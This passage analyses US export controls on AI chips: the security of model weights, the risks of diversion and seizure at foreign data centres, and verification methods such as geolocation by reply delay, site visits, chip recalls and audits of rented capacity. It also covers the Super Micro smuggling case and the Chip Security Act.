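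A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, compared stealing weights to stealing chips in ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, because the thief no longer needs the computing power used to train the model. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

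The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS removed that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Protection of the weights at a foreign site now depends mainly on the conditions officials write into a licence and what the developer demands of the operator.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides a scale for that protection. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. Its five security levels (SL) describe the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand:

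- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of capable state agencies
- SL5: a leading state that has made the theft a top priority.

States have reason to steal a leading model, which suggests requiring sites to meet at least SL4. But in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. If it is roughly right, an SL4 requirement would rule out most sites in the United States too. A more practical test is whether the foreign site is at least as secure as the developer's own sites at home and has a funded plan to improve.

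The top security levels are harder to reach abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a company needs help from its state's intelligence and security agencies to withstand another state. It is unclear which state should provide that help to an American developer in the Gulf. The host's agencies would learn how the site is defended and might want the model weights for themselves. American agencies could help only as far as the host gave them access.

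This is a reason to restrict what a site may do rather than reject it. A site with SL2 protection could still train weather models or run published models, whose weights anyone can download.

Choosing the right site also does little to protect the know-how behind a model. According to a later RAND report, developers can keep weights in one secure place, but research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An engineer who leaves a well-guarded site in Abu Dhabi to join a rival takes some of those insights along.

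### Exposure to seizure and attack

Published work mostly considers seizure from the host country's perspective. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes a trade-off between getting high-performance data centres and limiting foreign legal claims over them. It advises governments to consider how much political capital they would spend contesting such claims.

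The exporting country has the opposite concern. The more control the host has over a site, the less able the United States is to enforce its laws there after a coup or a dispute with the host government. Even at a site that an American company runs, the host controls the police, the land and the electricity.

The risk of seizure should not rule out a site by itself, because any government, even an allied one, can change, and officials can reduce the potential damage by restricting the size of the cluster. The AI Diffusion Rule did this with its 7% limit for approved companies and a cap on ordinary licences that Heim put at roughly 50,000 H100s per country.

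On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 of Amazon's cloud services had problems.

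Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that data centres have physical locations that drones can hit. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails, but the strikes took two of the three offline on the same day. Backup sites that protect against a fire or a power cut can therefore fail together in a war. A bank can move its software to another country, but a developer halfway through a training run on 100,000 chips would struggle to find another 100,000.

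The strikes also make alliances harder to use as a criterion. BIS cited Emirati help against Iran when it eased controls on the UAE in July 2026. That help may be some evidence that the Emirati government will help prevent diversion, but it also gives Iran a reason to attack the country's data centres.

### Whether large clusters are the easy case

As the White House's adviser on AI, David Sacks argued at an Amazon conference in June 2025 that critics had exaggerated the risk of diversion (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). He said people talked as if smugglers could carry AI chips in a briefcase, when the chips actually came in racks eight feet tall that weighed two tons. "They don't walk out doors," he said, adding that it was easy to verify where they were. In March 2026 he again dismissed the idea that every chip sold to the UAE would be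 diverted (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

Sacks is mostly right about theft from a finished cluster. If each rack holds 72 chips, a thief would have to remove 139 racks, weighing nearly 280 tons, to get 10,000 chips. *An International Agreement* says that clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000.

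Counting chips still has limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an operator could hide chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, or move them during an inspection. Racks can also be shipped elsewhere before anyone installs them, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. The argument for counting is strongest once the racks are running in a known building that officials can enter.

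The bigger weakness, as with Megaspeed, is that counting racks does not show who is using them, and a barred tenant is easier to overlook at a large site. A tenant using 758 H100s, enough to pass BIS's threshold, would take up 38% of a 2,000-chip data centre but only 0.8% of a 100,000-chip one.

#### An invented example

Consider an invented site with 100,000 chips and a 2% chance each year of losing a tenth of them to theft. On average it loses

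0.02 × 0.10 × 100,000 = 200 chips a year

Now suppose the operator rents 30% of the site's capacity to a concealed customer from a restricted country. The customer can use 30,000 chips, 150 times as many as in the previous case, and no chips leave the site.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. The 200 is an average that includes many years without a theft, while the 30,000 assumes that the concealed customer definitely exists. Stolen chips also stay stolen for the rest of their working lives, whereas renting can stop when somebody discovers it. Measuring both in chip-years (one chip used for one year) corrects for this:

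theft = yearly chance × share stolen × chips × years of working life left

renting = yearly chance × share rented × chips × years until discovery

In the first row below, the chips have four years left, the chance of a new concealed customer is also 2% a year, and officials discover the renting after one year. The other rows change one or two inputs. Each figure is the average number of chip-years that barred users gain from one year's thefts or new rentals.

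| Inputs changed | Theft | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 600 |
| Frequent rack counts cut the chance of theft to 0.5% | 200 | 600 |
| Thieves take half the chips | 4,000 | 600 |
| Good customer checks cut the chance of renting to 0.5% | 800 | 150 |
| Poor customer checks raise the chance of renting to 10% | 800 | 3,000 |
| Poor checks, and renting lasts four years | 800 | 12,000 |

The number of chips appears in both formulas, so if the other inputs stay the same, doubling the cluster doubles both risks and does not affect which is larger. But size can change the other inputs. It makes stealing a large share of the chips harder, since half of this site would fill almost 700 racks. It does not limit renting in the same way, because an operator can rent out 30% or even 90% of a site without moving any hardware.

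Customer checks therefore matter more than rack counts at a large site. In these examples, the result for renting ranges from 150 to 12,000 chip-years depending on customer checks, while the result for theft ranges only from 200 to 800 depending on rack counts. An official who believed that concealed renting was very unlikely would conclude that rack counts matter more. With theft at 800 chip-years, the two risks are equal when the chance of concealed renting is about 2.7% a year and officials discover it within one year.

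Small sites reverse the order. A 500-chip site has only seven racks, and thieves could take them all. If the same 100,000 chips were spread across 200 such sites, each with a 2% annual chance of losing everything, theft would remove an average of 2,000 chips a year instead of 200. So Sacks is right that large clusters are easier to protect from smugglers, but his argument does not address remote use of the chips.

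### Comparing three invented sites

Electricity supply often determines where a large cluster can go before anyone considers diversion. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in the ChinaTalk discussion that the West was short of data centre capacity. One argument for the Gulf deals, made in The Cipher Brief, was that energy shortages and permits were holding back construction in the United States. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific host more than 90% of the leading firms' projected AI computing capacity, in clusters that strain regional grids. It describes the Middle East as an emerging location with financial incentives and little competition for land.

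Suppose a developer wants 100,000 chips and has three possible sites. One is in an allied country with scarce power. Another is in a Gulf state with ample power, where outsiders can learn little about an operator's tenants. The third is in a transshipment hub, where smugglers can hide diverted servers among ordinary cargo but courts can make a company hand over its records. All the figures are invented. The calculation again assumes that thieves take 10% of the chips, a concealed customer rents 30%, the chips have four years left, and officials discover the rental after one year.

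| | Allied country | Gulf state | Transshipment hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power available now | 60 MW | 150 MW | 120 MW |
| Chips the site can run | 40,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Yearly chance of theft | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Yearly chance of a concealed customer | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Chip-years diverted by theft | 80 | 400 | 960 |
| Chip-years diverted by renting | 120 | 1,500 | 480 |
| Chip-years diverted per 100 chips | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
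| Yearly chance of losing the whole site to attack or seizure | 0.2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Average chips lost that way each year | 80 | 3,000 | 400 |

If the developer can manage with 40,000 chips, the allied country is the best choice on every measure of risk. If it needs all 100,000 in one place now, only the Gulf site can take them, and the official has to decide whether any conditions would make that site acceptable.

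The Gulf state and the hub have nearly the same diversion risk per chip, but they need different conditions. If detailed reports on customers cut the Gulf site's chance of a concealed tenant from 5% to 1%, its total risk would fall from 1.9 to 0.7 chip-years per 100 chips. Halving the chance of theft there with more rack counts would lower the total only to 1.7. At the hub, checking serial numbers from the factory to the data centre might cut the chance of theft from 3% to 1%, and the total risk from 1.8 to 1.0.

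The developer could also split the cluster, with 40,000 chips in the allied country and 60,000 at the hub. Diversion would then average 1,280 chip-years, a third less than the 1,900 at the Gulf site. The split would work only if the developer could train one model across two distant sites, which is slower and harder than training at one site.

How much the last two rows should count depends on who is comparing the sites. On average the Gulf site loses 3,000 chips a year to attack or seizure, far more than it loses to theft. An export official concerned only with diversion can largely ignore attacks, because a barred customer can't use a chip that a drone has destroyed, but the owner and any government that depends on the models can't ignore them. Seizure is more serious than attack for the export official, because a hostile new government could keep the chips running or sell them.

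### Sites for an international agreement

Some researchers want a treaty that lets governments check one another's AI development, which would require sites that are easy to inspect. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement* would require governments to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to inspection. Governments could not spread their chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor, and they would try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers.

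*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that monitoring needs fewer governments to take part if chips are concentrated in fewer countries. But it warns that better distributed training methods could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. Inspectors might then have to visit fairly small sites as well.

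Ease of inspection is also a reason not to build beside a military base. The host would have to bring foreign officials close to things it keeps secret, which would give it a ready excuse to turn them away.

Researchers disagree about whether data centres should be built far from cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend putting AI infrastructure far from population centres. They expect rival states to threaten sabotage against any country that seems close to dominance through AI, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and distance would reduce civilian deaths. *An International Agreement* does not require distance, because governments could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, and because many data centres already stand near cities. The disagreement is partly about how a shutdown would happen, since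 distance matters far more if governments use missiles than if they cut the power.

Both proposals conflict with the owner's interest in a site that nobody can easily disable. The draft treaty favours concentrating chips partly because they are then easier to watch and, if a government breaks the agreement, easier to disable. This is meant to discourage cheating. But concentration also means that the owner could lose everything in a single attack or seizure.

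Suppose every site has a 1% chance of being lost each year. One site with 100,000 chips would lose an average of 1,000 chips a year, and so would four sites with 25,000 each. Splitting the chips across four independent sites raises the annual chance of losing at least one site from 1% to 3.9%, but it lowers the chance of losing all the chips in the same year from 1% to one in 100 million.

The sites are independent only if different events threaten them. All four could be lost to the same war or change of government if they were in one country, as the strikes on the UAE suggest. A reasonable compromise is a handful of large, declared sites in countries unlikely to face the same crisis. Inspectors could still visit them all, though they would have to deal with more governments.

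### What it costs to refuse a site

A refused buyer may build elsewhere, wait, give up or turn to Chinese chips. The risk that it will turn to Chinese chips is the main argument for approving doubtful sites. In his June 2025 remarks, Sacks warned that regulating American AI too tightly could lose the market to China. Switching also puts buyers beyond the reach of American conditions, because BIS can ask for the customer list of a data centre that wants Nvidia's chips but has little leverage over one that runs on Huawei's.

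There is fairly good evidence that switching has been difficult. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, an opinion piece on the 2025 agreements, argues that China has an acute shortage of AI chips, so any it sent to the Gulf would reduce its own supply. Black-market prices support this, because buyers in China would hardly pay a premium for smuggled American hardware if good Chinese chips were plentiful. If the charges over B300 servers in Taiwan are correct, smugglers were still sending new models in 2026.

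American law is another obstacle to using Chinese chips. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes BIS guidance that using advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, risks breaking American export rules. BIS reasons that the chips' makers probably relied on American technology without a licence. Morgan Lewis notes that the penalties can include prison and the loss of export privileges. This would worry a cloud company that also wants American servers or has American customers much more than a state-owned operator with no American business.

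None of this evidence measures how many refused buyers switch. A shortage can end, and Huawei might sell scarce chips abroad at a loss to win customers who would stay for years. Refusal would then become more damaging over time, because engineers write software for the chips they have and become reluctant to change.

The risk of losing a customer to Huawei does not justify approving a site that fails one of the basic conditions. Suppose an operator refuses to identify the tenants of a 100,000-chip site and threatens to buy from Huawei instead. If it does, those chips come out of China's limited supply. If officials give in, an unknown share of 100,000 American chips may end up serving Chinese developers. The threat deserves more weight when the operator has passed the checks and only the country's rating prevents approval, since refusal would lose an honest customer and prevent little diversion.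 A fall in the black-market premium for American chips would be an early sign that such threats had become more credible.

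## Confirming that the chips stay where they were approved

After the chips arrive, officials need a way to find out whether they are still there a year later. Paperwork and remote checks are cheap, so it makes sense to start with them and use the results to decide which sites to visit.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that could be in use within about a year and rates how reliably each would detect a violation. A method rated high is hard to evade even for a well-funded company with state backing. Medium means that a sophisticated smuggler could evade it, and low means that a moderately resourced one could. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results. The table covers eight of the methods and leaves out two checks that sellers make on buyers before a sale.

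| Method | Authors' rating | Access needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Low | Records | Forged papers |
| Delay-based location | High | A network reply from the chip | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Cameras installed on site | Faked video |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | Staff carrying a camera | Faked video |
| Site visit | High | Entry to the building | Replicas and moved labels |
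| Short-notice return of named chips | High | Chips taken out of service | Chips missing from the register |
| Audit of customer checks | Medium | The exporter's files | Customers the exporter left out |
| Audit of rented capacity | Medium | Billing and usage records | Tenants behind a reseller |

### Shipping documents

The inspector picks a random sample of chips and traces each one through its paperwork from the factory to the data centre. The inspector first compares the purchase order, invoice and end-user statement with what BIS authorised, then compares the authorised shipment with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's log. If a licence covers 4,000 chips for a site in Johor and the warehouse logged 3,600, someone has to account for the other 400.

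BIS already has the authority to check companies' records, though Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so. Chips are harder to trace after the first resale. A foreign reseller must obey the EAR, but American officials may need its government's help to see its records. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers.

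The low rating seems right. In several of the smuggling cases, the documents were allegedly consistent with one another but listed a false end user, so comparing them would not have exposed the deception.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's distance can be checked by timing its answer to a message, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in the glass of an optical fibre. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to it and sends it back. If the whole exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most half of that time to travel in each direction:

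greatest possible distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 km

A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. (A radio link through air is about half as fast again as fibre, so a very cautious official would use 300 instead of 200.)

How useful this is depends on how far the approved site is from China. The nearest part of China to Singapore is Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore rules out China by a wide margin. Bangkok is roughly 800 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland coast, so the limit there would be under 2 milliseconds, and ordinary network delay could use up most of that.

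An operator who delays a reply only makes the chip look further away. The greater danger is that officials judge distance by typical internet speeds, because a smuggler with a fast private line could then make a distant chip seem close. The formula above is less exposed to this because it already assumes a direct fibre. An attacker who controlled a landmark could also falsify the timings, and anyone who extracted a chip's key could have another machine answer for it.

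The method cannot locate chips that are in transit, in a warehouse or switched off. A chip that doesn't respond might therefore be in Shenzhen, or in a box in Johor until electricity is available. Officials could ask each operator for an installation date and treat a lack of response after that date as a reason to visit. Without such a rule, the high rating looks generous, because a broker who diverts servers before installation would never face the check.

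Like a count of racks, it also can't reveal who is using a chip.

Checking the chips' location costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At the price in the Super Micro case, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips with their servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version that works on Nvidia's H100.

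#### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it described as opt-in. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The operator installs a small program that sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors from the servers to an online dashboard. Nvidia has published the program's source code and says the program cannot alter the machines.

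Every day, or on demand, the software also has each chip sign a record of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares that record with the expected values. This proves that the chip is genuine, but it works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 and H200, which appear in many of the smuggling cases.

Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from the delay in replies. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to that of guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That is normally enough to identify the country but not the building.

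In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they want to become official partners, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports, citing Bloomberg. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. Their computing power is probably around 1% of what chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025.

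When the software was still optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement deals with part of that problem, but it does not address front companies that claim to want servers for their own use, or buyers inside the United States like the property company in the Janford case. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing.

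#### Security, privacy and sales

Some customers fear that a feature for locating chips could also be used to break into them or switch them off. Nvidia long resisted proposals for tracking hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, a choice Jacobs interprets as a response to this fear. Any added software still gives attackers something new to attack. Avellar and Grunewald would limit this risk by giving the location function only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip.

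The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, than against location checks themselves. A signed reply contains nothing about the customer's work, but Fleet Intelligence also collects utilisation and power readings, from which Nvidia could probably tell how busy a customer's business is. A separate body could run the location check without collecting those readings.

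It is hard to say how many sales would be lost. A buyer that doesn't want an American company locating its chips might choose a Chinese supplier, although scarce supply makes that difficult for now. Nvidia's decision to impose the software on foreign neoclouds suggests that the company expects to keep most of them as customers, or expects Congress to require something similar anyway.

### Looking by video

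If the location data look wrong, an inspector can ask to see the machines remotely, for example through fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would be in view of another, so that the second would record anyone who covered or moved the first.

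The other option is a guided walkthrough, which suits sites without installed cameras. An employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just read out.

Both methods are vulnerable to convincing fake video, which AI can now generate live. Unpredictable instructions and cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key make faking harder. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest laser scanners that detect movement around guarded equipment, because a cheat would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. They rate both methods "medium", which seems fair because the operator still controls the room.

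### Visiting the site

Before a site visit, the operator sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then find a random sample of the listed chips, photograph them and report any that are missing. The inspectors should choose which chips to look for, preferably after they arrive.

#### How many chips to check

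Suppose 5% of the chips on the list have gone. One chip picked at random has a 95% chance of being in place. If the sample is small compared with the site, the chance that all *n* chips in it are in place is very nearly 0.95ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 59 chips this comes to 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951, or about 95%. The size of the site hardly matters. The share missing matters a great deal:

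| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance that a sample of 59 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 26% |

If 0.5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site were missing, the loss would be 500 chips, worth about $15 million at the Super Micro price. An inspector who checked 59 chips would probably miss it.

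The calculation assumes that the operator's inventory is complete. If an operator has shipped out 500 of its 10,000 chips and deleted them from the list, an inspector who samples from the remaining 9,500 will find every chip sampled. So the list has to come from someone other than the operator. BIS's licence and export records would help, but they show what arrived over the years, not what should be there today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require operators to keep inventory logs, though companies in the validated end user programme had to.

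The picks must also be independent. If smugglers removed whole servers of eight chips each and the inspector opens eight servers, she has checked 64 chips but made only eight independent picks, so her chance of finding any missing chips is 34%.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that nobody can put a missing chip's serial number on something else. If an operator can do this, inspecting a larger sample does not help.

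#### The Super Micro indictment

American prosecutors allege that this happened to servers from Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which accuses the defendants of placing thousands of non-working replicas where a Southeast Asian buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. Some replicas were on display for an audit by the manufacturer's own compliance team in August 2025.

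The defendants allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection after moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the inspection took place in December 2025 and that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, made false statements to the officer. According to the indictment, as cited by Avellar and Grunewald, one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

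Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. The third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors describe the second staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed it.

If the account is right, the inspection was weak because counts and labels could be accepted as proof of what was inside the boxes. Inspectors could have switched on a few servers of their own choosing and had the chips sign a random number. A replica has no chip or key, so it couldn't have produced the signature. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a first screen and a signed reply as confirmation. They also recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against the names sent in advance.

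A remote check might have revealed the problem earlier. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in spring 2025, about three months before the company's audit. If the buyer had promised an installation date, officials could have asked why none of those machines had come online.

### Calling chips back

Inspectors can also have the owner send chips to them. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm that each chip was genuine and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

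The 48-hour deadline makes it hard, but not impossible, to fetch chips back from China. A flight from Guangzhou to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organised smuggler might return one or two chips in time. Returning 59 at once, from machines that a Chinese customer is using, would be far harder.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that recalling chips would place a light burden on owners, because data centres already replace failed ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American research centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so a single recall of 59 would more than double that year's work. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would add 13%. The burden would be small if BIS spread a national sample over many sites, but BIS would then learn little about any one of them. Removing a single chip is also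 awkward in Nvidia's newest racks, where several chips share one liquid-cooled board.

BIS would need a register of every chip and its owner, and resellers and foreign governments would have to help keep it up to date. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number. One suggestion for limiting the cost is to start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Nobody has used the method for export controls, so its high rating is a prediction.

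### Auditing customer checks and rented capacity

None of the methods so far would expose a concealed tenant. For that, auditors have to read files.

One audit would cover the checks that exporters must make on their customers. Exporters would upload a report on each large customer, covering its owners, its sites and any warning signs. A BIS system would compare the reports with licences and shipment records and flag every large customer without a report. This comparison matters because an exporter with something to hide would probably file no report on that customer.

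The other audit covers what a data centre rents to whom. From allocation logs and bills, the operator or an auditor works out how much computing each customer has used:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor can compare that total with the hours the operator billed and the power it drew.

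Avellar and Grunewald proposed this audit before the November 2026 rule, which uses a slightly different measure. The rule limits the capacity a customer can use at one time, not the total computing it does over a period. A Chinese-owned company that rents 500 H100s for a year can do the same amount of work as one that rents 1,500 for four months. But the first has access to 7.9 million TPP and the second to 23.7 million, so only the second exceeds the 12 million threshold. An auditor would therefore need to see how many chips each customer had on each date.

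Tenants can also hide behind resellers, so even accurate data centre logs may list the wrong company. They can also split their work among several operators. One proposal is for cloud companies to share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. That would reveal a developer renting 400 H100s from each of six operators, though the November rule may allow this if the sites are separate.

The paper rates this audit only medium. It may still be more useful at a large site than any of the methods rated high, because concealed renting can divert more computing power there than theft can.

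### What inspectors learned in Iraq

In its early decades the IAEA mostly inspected facilities one by one, following fixed procedures, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspecting declared sites can confirm a government's declaration, but it is a poor way to find sites the government left out. The agency later adopted what it calls a state-level approach, in which it plans inspections based on everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities.

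An export official who visits only registered data centres could make the same mistake, because chips sent to an unregistered warehouse would not be on any of the official's lists.

Chip inspectors do have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips and know how many they have sold. Iraq, by contrast, could produce nuclear material that no outsider had counted. With chips, officials can start from the number sold and try to account for each one. Comparing a country's chip imports with what its data centres can run, as described earlier, could therefore reveal missing chips even if every registered site had passed inspection.

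### BIS and private auditors

BIS could not carry out all of this with its present resources. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, which the authors think would still leave a gap. If a site visit took one team a week, including travel and paperwork, a single visit to each of the 55 data centre projects operating in Malaysia would keep that team busy for more than a year. (Not all of the 55 will have controlled chips.)

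The paper therefore recommends that BIS accredit private auditors, who could visit sites, direct video walkthroughs and review customer files. No accreditation system exists yet. Grunewald also co-wrote the detailed proposal for one, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's favourable view of auditors.

If operators choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that finds many missing chips may lose clients to more lenient ones. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fee and repeating a random sample of their inspections. These safeguards would require money and staff, though far less than if BIS inspected every site itself.

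Leaving the checks to manufacturers creates a similar problem, because they want to keep selling to the customers they inspect. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance team was allegedly deceived, but two of the accused also worked there. Nvidia has the same conflict of interest when it verifies shipments at customers' sites, however good its inspectors are.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports.

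The version the committee approved would let the department choose periodic site audits, company statements or location signals, and waive parts of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. The department would not have to require tracking or a remote off switch, although some descriptions call the measure a "chip tracking" bill. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and the department would study further safeguards.

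The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own software now makes it hard to argue that locating a chip is infeasible. The claim that the method is untested is stronger, since nobody has published a trial against people trying to defeat it.

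Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro allegations support the point, because the replicas were allegedly ready before the inspectors came. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its own rules.

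By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her sources were unnamed, and Congress had not yet released the final text. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, exporters may not have to comply until late 2027.
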